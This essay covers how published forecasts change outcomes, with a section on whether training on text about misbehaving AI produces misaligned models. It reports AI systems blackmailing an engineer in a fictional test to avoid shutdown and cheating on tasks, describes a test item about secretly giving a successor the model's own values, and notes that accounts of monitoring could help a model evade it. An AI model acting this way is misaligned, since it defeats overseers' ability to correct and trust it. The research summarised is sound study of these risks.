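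| Associations | Each one's forecast | Average spending | Loss for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.600 | 1.800 | 0.380 |
| 2 | 1.867 | 1.933 | 0.389 |
| 5 | 1.956 | 1.978 | 0.396 |
| 10 | 1.979 | 1.989 | 0.398 |
| Very many | 2.000 | 2.000 | 0.400 |

Competition makes the forecasts more accurate but leaves more harm, because an association that misleads its readers takes the full loss from its own error and achieves only a small part of the reduction in harm. If five associations agreed to mislead people by publishing 1.6, each one's loss would fall from 0.396 to 0.380. They would do better still by agreeing to reduce the spending directly, for the same reason that a single association would.

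Several forecasters who retrain at the same time can fail to converge even if each would converge alone. Suppose the outcome is 10 minus 0.3 times the sum of all published forecasts, and each forecaster publishes the last outcome as its next forecast. A single forecaster has a sensitivity of 0.3 and converges quickly to about 7.7. With five forecasters, the combined sensitivity is 1.5. If they all start at 5, the outcome is 2.5. When they all publish 2.5, the outcome is 6.25, and the one after that is 0.625. The forecasts swing further above and below 4 each time and never reach it, although 4 is the forecast that would be accurate.

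Kehrenberg and colleagues describe research on several versions of this problem. Piliouras and Yu studied models that all influence one shared population, and worked out when the process converges and when it becomes chaotic. Narang and colleagues gave each forecaster a separate population that reacts to everyone's models. They found conditions under which simultaneous retraining reaches an equilibrium where each model is best for its own data. In a Nash equilibrium, by contrast, no forecaster can gain by changing its model, even after counting its own influence. Reaching a Nash equilibrium requires other methods, because ordinary retraining doesn't account for that influence.

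Fybish and Susnjak mention making forecasters compete for a fixed total reward as a possible remedy for dishonest forecasts. If two forecasters are rewarded according to the difference between their scores, neither gains by making the event easier for both to predict. This works only if the score is all they care about. Selling products and discouraging rivals can easily be worth more to an AI developer than a forecasting prize.

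### Applying the theory to a frontier developer

The two recent surveys describe a field with many theorems and little evidence from real use. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no dataset that records a real distribution map, which would require deploying many models and collecting the data that followed each. Researchers usually take a fixed real dataset and simulate a reaction to the model. Perdomo and colleagues, for example, used real credit records in their 2020 simulations and assumed that borrowers would change some of their details by a set formula.

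Fybish and Susnjak suggest that organisations place each model on a grid according to how strongly it changes its environment and how serious the consequences are. A frontier developer can probably judge that the consequences of its forecasts could be serious. It has much less basis for judging how strongly those forecasts change their environment, because nobody has measured how strongly rival developers respond to each other's forecasts.

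Retraining also takes too many rounds. Even in the spending example, where each round halves the error, removing 97 percent of it takes the association five rounds, or five years with annual forecasts. Kehrenberg and colleagues consider repeated retraining practical only when new data are easy to get, usually because engineers can simulate people's reactions. Drivers may adjust to a navigation system within hours, but borrowers can take years to adjust to a lending model. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no solution when the deployer has to wait for real reactions that slow.

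Engineers can use scarce data better in several ways. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that when people react strongly, engineers can reach a stable model faster by improving it privately for longer before each release. If engineers know an upper limit on the sensitivity, they can also rule out some models without trying them, because a model's influence can't compensate for sufficiently bad performance on existing data. Another approach is to assume a simple form for the map, estimate it from a few observations and optimise against the estimate. Lin and Zrnic found that this can beat methods that assume less, even when the assumed form is somewhat wrong, if data are scarce enough. This approach suits a developer best, though its result would depend heavily on what the developer assumed about its rivals.

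The basic theory also assumes that the map stays fixed, so that releasing the same model twice has the same effect both times. A forecast of automated AI research would be unlikely to have had the same effect in 2023 as in 2026, when rivals had more chips, more capable models and several years of experience with such forecasts. Researchers have extended the theory to populations that adjust gradually, so that today's data depend on yesterday's data as well as on the model. These extensions still assume a fixed rule of adjustment, but AI developers may change how they respond to each other.

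Even if the map stayed the same, it would be hard to learn from past forecasts. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) shows that records of forecasts and outcomes are generally not enough to learn it. If the forecaster always derives the forecast from the known facts in the same way, nobody can separate the effect of the forecast from the effect of those facts. Suppose a developer predicts rapid progress whenever its research is going well, and its rivals then speed up. The rivals may have reacted to the forecast or made the same discoveries themselves.

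Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify conditions that would help, including random variation in the forecasts, which gives similar cases different predictions, and rounding, which can put two nearly identical cases on either side of a cut-off. A developer makes too few forecasts for either to help much. It also can't give a random half of its rivals a forecast of 2028 and the rest a forecast of 2031, because they would compare what they received.

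The audience also considers why the forecaster is speaking. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) explains that performative prediction assumes people's reactions change smoothly with the model and doesn't model what they want. Related work on strategic classification gives people goals, such as getting a loan, and assumes they know the lender's rule. Even then, a stable model can cease to exist if a small fraction of people don't act strategically, according to research that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe. Neither approach, in its usual form, accounts for people who wonder whether the forecaster is trying to manipulate them.

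In the spending example, suppose companies know that the association wants to reduce spending, and they add a correction to its forecast before they react. In equilibrium the association publishes 1.8, and the companies read this as 2 and spend 2. The forecast no longer reduces spending, but it is still wrong by 0.2, so the association's loss is 0.42, compared with 0.40 for an honest forecast that the companies believed. The association can't simply switch to honesty. If it published 2, the companies would read that as 2.2 and spend 2.1, raising its loss to 0.425.

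A forecaster who gives an honest warning can also lose trust if people heed it and prevent the harm. Fybish and Susnjak give epidemic forecasts as an example. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner mention one extension of the theory in which inaccurate predictions weaken people's later reactions.

A frontier developer's audience is unusually suspicious and well informed. Kehrenberg and colleagues cite a remark by Izzo and colleagues that people are unlikely to react to a model's exact parameters unless most of them are data scientists. Rival developers employ many data scientists, and they know that a published date may be meant to attract investors, recruit staff or persuade governments. To get rivals to believe the date, a developer would have to show them the evidence behind it, which it often withholds to keep them from speeding up.

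## AI models that learn from forecasts about AI

Forecasts about AI may also change how AI systems behave without first persuading an investor or a rival. Developers pretrain their models on text from the internet, which includes scenarios such as *AI 2027*, research papers on how AI might deceive people, and a lot of fiction about murderous computers. A model learns from this text how people expect an AI to act, and its developer then turns it into an AI assistant.

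Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* suggests role-play as one mechanism. A language model continues a text in whatever way its training data make likely, so if a prompt reads like the start of a story about a scheming machine, the model will probably write that the machine schemes. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, an idea Turner (2025) set out in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI*. Misalignment here means behaviour that the developers did not intend, such as deceiving users or resisting shutdown.

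### The pretraining experiment

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled test of the idea. They trained models from scratch with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Each model learned from 500 billion tokens (the small pieces into which software cuts text) and then from 50 billion more in midtraining, a shorter stage with higher-quality material. The four main versions differed in what they read about AI:

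- **Unfiltered.** This model read ordinary web text, including whatever it contained about AI.
- **Filtered.** The researchers removed any document with a term such as "HAL 9000" or "OpenAI", or with a pair of words such as "robot" and "manipulates". This took out 9.3 percent of the pretraining text, which they replaced with repeats of other documents.
- **Misalignment added.** About 1 percent of the training text consisted of extra documents in which an AI chooses a harmful action.
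- **Alignment added.** The extra documents instead showed an AI facing the same kinds of choice and acting well.

Other AI models wrote the extra documents in the style of news articles, research papers, textbook chapters and film summaries.

The misalignment test has 4,174 questions, each with a situation and two possible actions. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from texts about AI safety. One is based on a passage in *AI 2027* in which an AI system plans to make its successor loyal to itself. In it, the model must design its own successor and choose whether the successor will follow the developers' specification or secretly keep the model's present values. The misalignment rate is the share of questions on which a model picks the harmful action, averaged over eight versions of the prompt.

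The extra documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. The researchers wrote no documents for the other 1,503 questions, to test whether the effect carried over to new situations. They also trained some models on the extra documents only in a short final stage, using about a tenth as much of this text.

| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without | Questions with matching documents, after later training |
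|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 39.6% | 33.5% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 21.7% | 27.7% |
| Misalignment added throughout | 50.8% | 40.1% | 20.9% |
| Misalignment added at the end | 73.5% | 67.9% | 42.6% |
| Alignment added throughout | 9.2% | 5.9% | 9.3% |
| Alignment added at the end | 0.9% | 0.6% | 9.4% |
| Filtered, alignment added throughout | 4.2% | 4.0% | 7.3% |

The good examples had by far the most consistent effect, which carried over to situations the examples didn't cover. Bad examples had little effect when the researchers spread them throughout training, but a large effect when they came at the end.

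The filtering result bears most directly on published forecasts, because it concerns text that was already on the internet, but it is also harder to interpret. The filter removed neutral and favourable writing too, including a news report about a university discussion of military ethics, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from removing frightening scenarios. Also, a model that always picks the first option scores exactly 50 percent, because the researchers present every question in both orders. The unfiltered model had the strongest tendency to favour one answer position, which may have pushed its score towards 50.

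### What survived later training

Tice and colleagues then gave every model the same further training, on about 2 million example conversations and over 250,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The last column of the table gives the results when the prompt also told the model to be helpful, honest and harmless. The gap between the unfiltered model and the one with good examples throughout shrank from 35.5 percentage points to 24.2, about two thirds of its original size, and less than half of the benefit of filtering remained.

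The model trained on bad examples throughout pretraining ended up better behaved than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that represents it more clearly. Adding the same documents at the end of pretraining made the model behave worse than the unfiltered one, so the timing matters, but nobody has a good explanation of why.

Ordinary training can achieve similar scores. OLMo 2, an open model of about the same size that had none of this treatment, scored 7.7 percent with the same prompt. The researchers' own later training left out reinforcement learning, and its safety examples mostly concerned toxic or dangerous requests rather than the deception and power-seeking in the test. They trained each version only once, so they could not measure how much the scores vary between identical runs.

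### Attempts to repeat the result in larger models

For *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, OpenAI trained a model about the size of its o4-mini on some 340 million tokens of the same documents. The paper compares three versions, one with good examples, one with bad examples and one with neither. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and similar problems, with no safety training.

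On the two-choice questions, the models ranked in the order that Tice and colleagues would predict, though the differences were smaller. In more realistic conversations, the models trained on good and bad examples mostly behaved similarly, and both did at least as well as the model trained on neither. On one test of concern for human wellbeing, the model trained on text about misbehaving AI did better than the one trained on text about well-behaved AI. When the models acted as agents, using tools to work through tasks, their average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that training on any documents about alignment may help a model recognise when the issue arises.

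Anthropic got a more positive result with different documents. In 2025 it had found that Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the models' safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations, so when they acted as agents, they fell back on what they had learned about AI characters in pretraining. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

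Anthropic trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, its statement of how the model should behave, together with stories about admirable AI systems. The best mixture cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. In a separate experiment on a smaller model, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning. But that reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness, while OpenAI's aimed only at capability, which may explain much of the difference between the two companies' results.

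Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026) quotes the company as attributing the blackmail mainly to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The experiments are only limited evidence for this. They show that training on stories about AI behaving well reduces blackmail, but Anthropic did not pretrain a Claude model without the stories about evil AI to see whether the blackmail disappeared. Training on conversations in which Claude advises people about ethical dilemmas worked even better, cutting the average rate on three such tests from 22 to about 1 percent, but this doesn't show what caused the behaviour either.

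In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million human-written web documents for those that most strongly activated features linked to misbehaviour in four open models. They found recurring stories about villains and domination. Further training on these documents did not reliably make the models misbehave, but training on question-and-answer pairs that an AI wrote from the same material did. Published scenarios are much more like the web documents than the question-and-answer pairs, so this result counts against a strong effect from any single scenario, though it does not rule out a gradual effect from a whole genre during pretraining.

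Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested how models of up to 110 billion parameters behave when documents and later examples in their training disagree. The documents described an invented world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading ships. In one set the clerks follow a charter of fair rules, and in another they maximise profit. The models then learned from 8,192 example decisions in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, the largest model followed the charter 90 percent of the time if it had been trained on the charter documents. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit cut this to 13 percent, even though the model had trained on 190 million tokens about the charter and still endorsed it in conversation.

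A few charter-following examples also had the reverse effect, cutting the profit-trained model's preference for profit from 92 to 46 percent. If descriptions of AI are this easy to override, frightening forecasts are less dangerous, but adding reassuring documents also helps less.

### The largest deployed models

None of these studies measures how much published scenarios affect the most capable models now in use. To find out, a developer would have to pretrain a frontier model both with and without such text, then put both versions through the rest of its full training process. Anthropic has used its methods on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, but it made many other changes at the same time. Kutasov and colleagues did most of their controlled experiments on Anthropic's small and medium-sized models.

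The effect could be weaker in frontier models, which receive far more reinforcement learning than the models in the original study. Geodesic Research, which led that study, now calls long reinforcement learning a likely cause of failures at the frontier and reports that the benefits of good examples have degraded in replications. The effect could also be stronger. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, is concerned that the problem may grow much worse once models classify themselves as superhuman AI, because people have written much darker things about superhuman AI.

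### Filtering, adding or leaving the data alone

A developer could remove the worrying text from the training data. In the original study, filtering lowered misalignment, but adding good examples lowered it much more. After later training, doing both was little better than adding good examples alone. In a forum discussion of *Alignment Pretraining*, one of its authors said they did not expect to recommend removing discussion of AI, because models would then reason much worse about the subject. That would make them less useful for alignment research and for advising people about AI.

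The case for narrow filtering is stronger, because a detailed account of how developers monitor a model's reasoning could help the model evade the monitoring, and removing a few such documents would sacrifice little general knowledge. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) suggest having an AI read the data before training and predict which failures the data will cause. When they removed the examples the AI flagged from real conversation data, models usually did better on multiple-choice tests, but the benefit in open conversation was unclear.

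Developers could instead add accounts of AI behaving well. In *Better Bedtime Stories for AI*, Finn (2026) also calls for improving the models' "imagination diet". Adding such accounts is the best-supported response, and in the original study it lowered average scores on capability tests by only two to four percentage points. But the kind of story seems to matter. Tice and colleagues tried adding AI companions to classic novels such as *Huckleberry Finn*, which worked much less well than documents about the dangerous situations themselves. Anthropic's successful stories described the characters' reasons as well as their actions. OpenAI also raises the possibility that such training makes models better at recognising a test without making them behave better outside it.

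Another option is to change what a model infers from bad behaviour. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Anthropic researchers found that models that learned to cheat on tasks became more broadly misaligned. Documents that broke the association between cheating and being a bad AI eliminated this broader misalignment.

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, would mostly leave training data unchanged. It argues in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* that pretraining has a minority influence on a model's alignment and that later training matters much more. For example, it says Claude 4 behaves like the helpful assistant it learned to be and not like the Terminator. The blackmail tests complicate that example because they involved the same generation of models, but Anthropic did fix the behaviour with further training. The AI Futures Project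 also has an obvious interest in concluding that its scenario did no harm.

The most serious objection to treating such text as dangerous is that people may stop publishing warnings. Turner added a disclaimer to his post saying that developers should change how they train models and that pessimists should keep sharing their opinions. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, thanked him for it. In the discussion of the post, Turner conceded that public debate would do some harm if the effect were strong and most developers did nothing about it, but he still guessed that the risks were worth discussing.

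He also doubted that self-censorship could make much difference among trillions of tokens, and the quantities in the experiment support him. The misaligned documents barely changed the model when spread throughout training, even though they were as long as about 85,000 scenarios of 50,000 words (roughly 65,000 tokens) each. Self-censorship would also deprive human readers of the warning, whereas a developer can leave a document out of its training data without stopping people from reading it.

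### A channel that the developer controls

A frontier developer chooses what its own models train on, though it can't choose how its rivals react to a forecast. In June 2026, Anthropic published a scenario in which people lose control of self-improving AI. It can decide whether the next Claude will train on that essay, and what else it will train on.

A developer can also measure the effect, which is rarely possible with human audiences, by comparing two copies of a model that differ only in whether their training data includes a set of scenarios. Tice and colleagues put the cost of each of their models at about $35,000. Pretraining a frontier model twice would be far too expensive for most purposes, but their late-stage experiments started from a single finished model and added only a billion tokens, half of them about AI. A large developer could run many such comparisons before deciding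 what to include.

An AI developer can control only its own models. Once a scenario is on the internet, other companies can train on it too, including some that do much less safety training afterwards.

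## Forecasts that push competitors to race

Managers at rival companies read published scenarios too, and a forecast can lead them to race even if all of them would rather go slowly. An invented game shows how. Two developers each choose whether to slow down or race. The table gives one developer's payoffs, and the other's are the same.

| Developer's choice | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
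| Slow down | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Two competing developers each do best if both slow down, because they then have time to make their systems safe. But a developer that slows down alone loses its customers and influence.

Let *q* be the chance that the rival races. Slowing down is worth 4(1 − *q*) on average, and racing is worth 3(1 − *q*) + 2*q*, or 3 − *q*. Slowing down is therefore better only if *q* is below one third.

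Suppose each developer thinks there is a 0.2 chance that the other will race. Slowing down has an expected payoff of 3.2 and racing has one of 2.8, so both slow down. A respected forecaster then predicts a race, and each developer raises its estimate to 0.4. The expected payoff is now 2.4 for slowing down and 2.6 for racing, so both race, and each gets 2 instead of the 4 it would have got if both had slowed down. Only their expectations of each other have changed. The forecaster can then cite the race as proof that the prediction was right, as Merton warned.

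A developer might race even if it thinks the forecast is wrong. It only has to believe there is more than a one in three chance that its rival will take the forecast seriously and race.

In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, racing is the better choice whatever a developer believes about its rival. If racing against a slow rival were worth 5 instead of 3, racing would be worth 5 − 3*q* on average, which is more than 4 − 4*q* for any possible *q*. Both developers would race with or without a forecast, even though both would be better off if both slowed down.

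*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models competition between countries by defining a country's security as its own AI capability minus a fixed multiple of its rival's. Extra capability therefore helps a country by the same amount whatever its rival does. The formula has no term for the harm that unsafe AI could do to the country that built it.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applies the same label to AI companies, on the grounds that slowing down together may be safer but slowing down alone risks defeat. Both statements are also true of the first game. The two games differ in whether a developer would still race if it were sure its rival had slowed down.

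Whether developers race depends partly on what they believe about the technology. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two competing countries. A country scores 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *W* if it loses safely, and racing lowers safety from 1 to 0.85. If *W* is zero, winning brings no advantage and racing only adds danger. A forecast that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate all the others implies that *W* is close to 1, which makes racing more attractive.

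Forecasts about the technology can change which choice is better in the two-developer game without changing what either developer expects the other to do. If the developers come to believe that winning is worth more, raising the payoff for racing against a rival that slows down from 3 to 3.6, slowing down is better only if *q*, the chance that the rival races, is below one sixth. Two developers who each put *q* at 0.2 would then race. If they instead come to believe that a race would probably end in disaster, lowering the payoff when both race from 2 to 1, slowing down is better whenever *q* is below one half. A single scenario can include both claims, along with a prediction that the rival will race.

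### When racing and restraint are both stable

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find a similar pattern in a game that unfolds over time. Two firms continually choose how fast to develop AI, while safety research advances at a fixed speed below the firms' maximum. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. Racing is the only equilibrium when the risk of disaster is low, pacing is the only one when it is high, and both are equilibria in between.

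A simplified version shows how large the risk has to be. Suppose that both firms' profits grow at a rate *k* when they race and at a lower rate *gk* when they keep level with safety research, where *g* is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' maximum. Racing brings a constant risk of disaster *λ* per year, and the firms discount future profits at a rate *r*. For each dollar of current annual profit,

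racing forever is worth 1 / (*r* − *k* + *λ*)

pacing forever is worth 1 / (*r* − *gk*)

Pacing is worth more if *λ* is greater than (1 − *g*)*k*. If profits would grow by 10 percent a year under racing and 5 percent under pacing, both firms would be better off pacing only if racing brought a risk of more than 5 percent a year. These firms care only about their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about harm to everyone else.

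In the middle range, whether the firms race can depend on what they expect of each other, because profits and risks alone do not determine the outcome. A published forecast could shift those expectations. Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival responds.

A little experimental evidence suggests that people react to rivals in this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development. Their position in the race and their history with rivals helped explain their unsafe choices, while their measured attitudes to risk did not significantly predict them. These were exploratory analyses of a simple game, so they are weak evidence about companies.

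### Knowing how close the rivals are

Forecasts also tell developers how far along their competitors are. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, studied whether such information makes a race more dangerous. Their model makes these assumptions:

- There are *n* teams, each with a capability *c* drawn at random between 0 and *μ* (mu).
- Each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1.
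- The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI. If *μ* is large, differences in capability matter more than cutting corners.
- The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.
- A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely. The enmity *e* runs from 0, where teams don't mind who wins, to 1, where losing is as bad as a disaster.

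If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of *μ*/(*en*). If each knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1). If every team knows every team's capability, the leading team wins and chooses *Δ*/*e*, where *Δ* is its lead over the second team. Whenever a formula gives more than 1, the team chooses full safety.

To illustrate the last case, suppose that enmity is 1, the leader's capability is 0.8 and the second team's is 0.6. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.3, its score would be 0.5, and the second team could win with a safety level just below 0.1. It would do so, because it prefers even a small chance of a safe win to losing. At a safety level of 0.2, the leader scores 0.6, which the second team could match only by abandoning safety. So the leader chooses 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent.

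Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the following chances of disaster for two teams:

| Importance of capability (*μ*) | Enmity (*e*) | Teams know nothing | Teams know only their own capability | Teams know both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Ignorance is the safest condition in every row. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take large risks, so the winner takes large risks only if every team is weak. When teams know everyone's capability, the leader takes large risks whenever the second team is close behind. But if enmity and the importance of capability are both low, as in the last row, knowing every team's capability can be safer than each team knowing only its own.

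Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to the first case, because teams knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Developers in 2026 can compare themselves on shared benchmarks and read forecasts that give dates for what comes next. In this model, that information makes the race more dangerous even if it is all correct.

The result depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. With two states whose scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability

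e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.72, and *m* measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.5 gives a 62 percent chance of winning if *m* is 1, and more than 99 percent if *m* is 10. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information makes the race more dangerous than private information only when leads are highly decisive. Otherwise, public information mainly shows some states that they are too far apart for cutting corners to be worthwhile.

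Both models assume the information is accurate. Emery-Xu and colleagues also discuss the effects of inaccurate information, using the first nuclear weapons as an example. American scientists worked quickly partly because they feared Germany would get the bomb first. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

### The missile gap

Another overestimate of a rival had large effects in the late 1950s. In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched the satellite Sputnik. In August 1958 US intelligence agencies judged that it could have 100 such missiles by about 1960 and 500 by 1961 or 1962. These figures described what Soviet industry could produce, but many politicians and journalists treated them as predictions of what Soviet leaders would do. Nikita Khrushchev's boasts about missile production encouraged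 this interpretation.

The agencies wrote their estimates for the president and senior officials, but leaks soon spread the idea of a "missile gap" to newspaper columnists and Congress. John F. Kennedy made it an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. President Eisenhower doubted that there was a gap, partly because of secret spy flights over the Soviet Union, but his administration still expanded its missile programmes.

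Satellite photographs then showed that the forecast was wrong. By September 1961, the agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had between 10 and 25 launchers for missiles that could reach the United States, which meant that the United States was ahead in long-range missiles.

The American build-up continued, and in January 1962 Kennedy reported that his administration had doubled both the rate of acquiring Polaris missile submarines and the country's capacity to produce Minuteman missiles. The United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary for most of this period, explained in a 1967 speech that planners had prepared for the largest build-up the Soviet Union might undertake, without evidence that it intended to build that much. He said that with better information the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal, and that the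 Soviet build-up was partly a reaction to the American one. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States.

The forecast was badly wrong about the early 1960s but may have helped produce a large Soviet force later in the decade. It can't have been the only cause, because the United States went on building after its leaders knew there was no gap. The air force had wanted a large missile force in any case, and McNamara was arguing against a further round of the arms race when he gave his account. Still, he had made many of the decisions he described, so his account is much better evidence of a forecast's influence than anything yet available about AI.

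### *Situational Awareness*

In his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner considered AGI strikingly plausible by 2027 and expected the US government to be running an AGI project by 2027 or 2028. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, he warned that China's leaders would come to see how important AGI was, and that the survival of free countries depended on who built it first. He called for a trillion-dollar expansion of computing and electricity to beat China.

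The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) describes Aschenbrenner's essay as widely read in policy circles. Five months after the essay appeared, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Aschenbrenner had proposed something similar, but the timing alone doesn't show that the commission got the idea from him. The comparison to the Manhattan Project was already familiar in Washington. According to Transformer, Sam Altman had told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official concluded that this was a sales pitch.

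The essay's best-documented effect is on investment. Aschenbrenner founded a hedge fund named after it. Transformer reports that the fund now manages over $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. The fund directs money to the expansion he predicted and recommended, and he profits if it happens. But the sum is small compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars that American companies are spending on data centres.

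His dates for AGI and for a government project have not yet passed. His forecast about China has little support so far. Transformer reports that AI+, China's main plan for the technology, does not mention AGI or superintelligence and focuses on using AI throughout the economy. The five-year plan published in March 2026 commits the country only to exploring ways of developing general AI, and the government has not pooled the country's computing power for a single project. Some Chinese companies do want to build AGI, but they have far less money than their American competitors.

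### *AI 2027*

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario about a race between China and OpenBrain, a fictional American AI company. Eli Lifland, a co-author, summarises the plot in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). OpenBrain has nearly automated coding by early 2027. China then steals a copy of its AI model, which puts China only months behind. OpenBrain's staff later find signs that the AI is sabotaging their safety research, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In one ending they keep racing, and AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other they slow down for a few months, which is just long enough to prevent this.

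Lifland says the AI 2027 team tried to write a slowdown ending that left more time for safety but couldn't find geopolitical assumptions that seemed realistic. In his review in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, Max Harms considered even the published slowdown wildly optimistic and the race the only realistic ending.

Almost a million people visited the scenario's website in the first few weeks, according to AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*, and members of the team gave talks at Harvard and OpenAI.

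*AI 2027* says that its scenario is not a recommendation and that its goal is accuracy. A footnote emphatically denies any attempt to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and expresses hope that the events described will not happen. Saffron Huang, who works on the social effects of AI, replied in Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted* that trying to predict AI's future accurately was counterproductive. She argues that the smooth story made the outcome seem inevitable, when it could have shown readers where their decisions might change it. By her account, Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's authors, answered that he did not expect it to influence events that much, that policy recommendations would follow, and that a broad public discussion was better than leaving the matter to a few powerful people. Huang thought he underestimated his influence.

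She seems to have been right on that last point. US Vice President JD Vance said in a 2025 interview that he had read the scenario. Asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. Some readers concluded that the story about China had overwhelmed the warning about safety. Others were encouraged that a vice president would even consider a pause. In terms of the two-developer game, Vance appeared to accept both that racing was dangerous and that the rival might race anyway. But he did not connect any decision to the scenario, and American officials had worried about losing to China for years before it appeared.

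The authors have revised their dates in both directions:

- **Before publication.** Kokotajlo's median forecast for the intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, moved from 2027 to 2028. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that the team kept 2027 because he still thought it the likeliest single year, and because changing the story would have been annoying.
- **Later forecasts.** His median for AGI moved back to about 2030 and Lifland's to about 2035, Lifland told AXRP. Lifland also acknowledged that critics had found real problems in the team's timelines model.
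- **February 2026.** Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that AI was progressing at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace on quantitative measures. They later raised this to about 75 percent.
- **Spring 2026.** AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028.
- **November 2026.** After METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was speeding up progress by about as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. They now expect AI to surpass the best human researchers in 2027, and they called for an industry-wide pause.

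The scenario's forecast of how China would respond, the part most likely to make Americans feel they have to race, has held up worse than its technical forecast. By mid-2026 in the story, China has "woken up", combined its AI projects and made computing power a priority. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, concluded that this did not seem to have happened, but estimated that AI was progressing at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace.

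In the same update, the team clarified that its dates now assume developers go as fast as the technology allows. This separates what is possible from what people will choose, so the forecast will not have been wrong if people heed the warning and slow down. But readers can easily miss this assumption, because the title of the November update says the intelligence explosion looks likely to happen in 2027 "after all", and the possibility of a slowdown appears only in the text.

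### Whether race language creates the race

The argument that talk of a race is itself dangerous predates all of these AI forecasts. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the risks of saying that countries and companies were racing from the risks of a real race, such as an incentive to cut corners. They also accepted that such talk reflected real changes, as companies were competing for a limited number of researchers and China had announced ambitious goals for global leadership.

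An article in Transformer, based on research that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, collects evidence of how people have since used the story. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. In 2024 opponents of SB 1047, a California bill to require safety testing of powerful models, argued that it would let China take the lead. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, although his main stated objection was that it regulated models by their size and cost instead of by how risky their uses were. The US defence department's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, but AI was improving fast, and the department might have asked for more money anyway.

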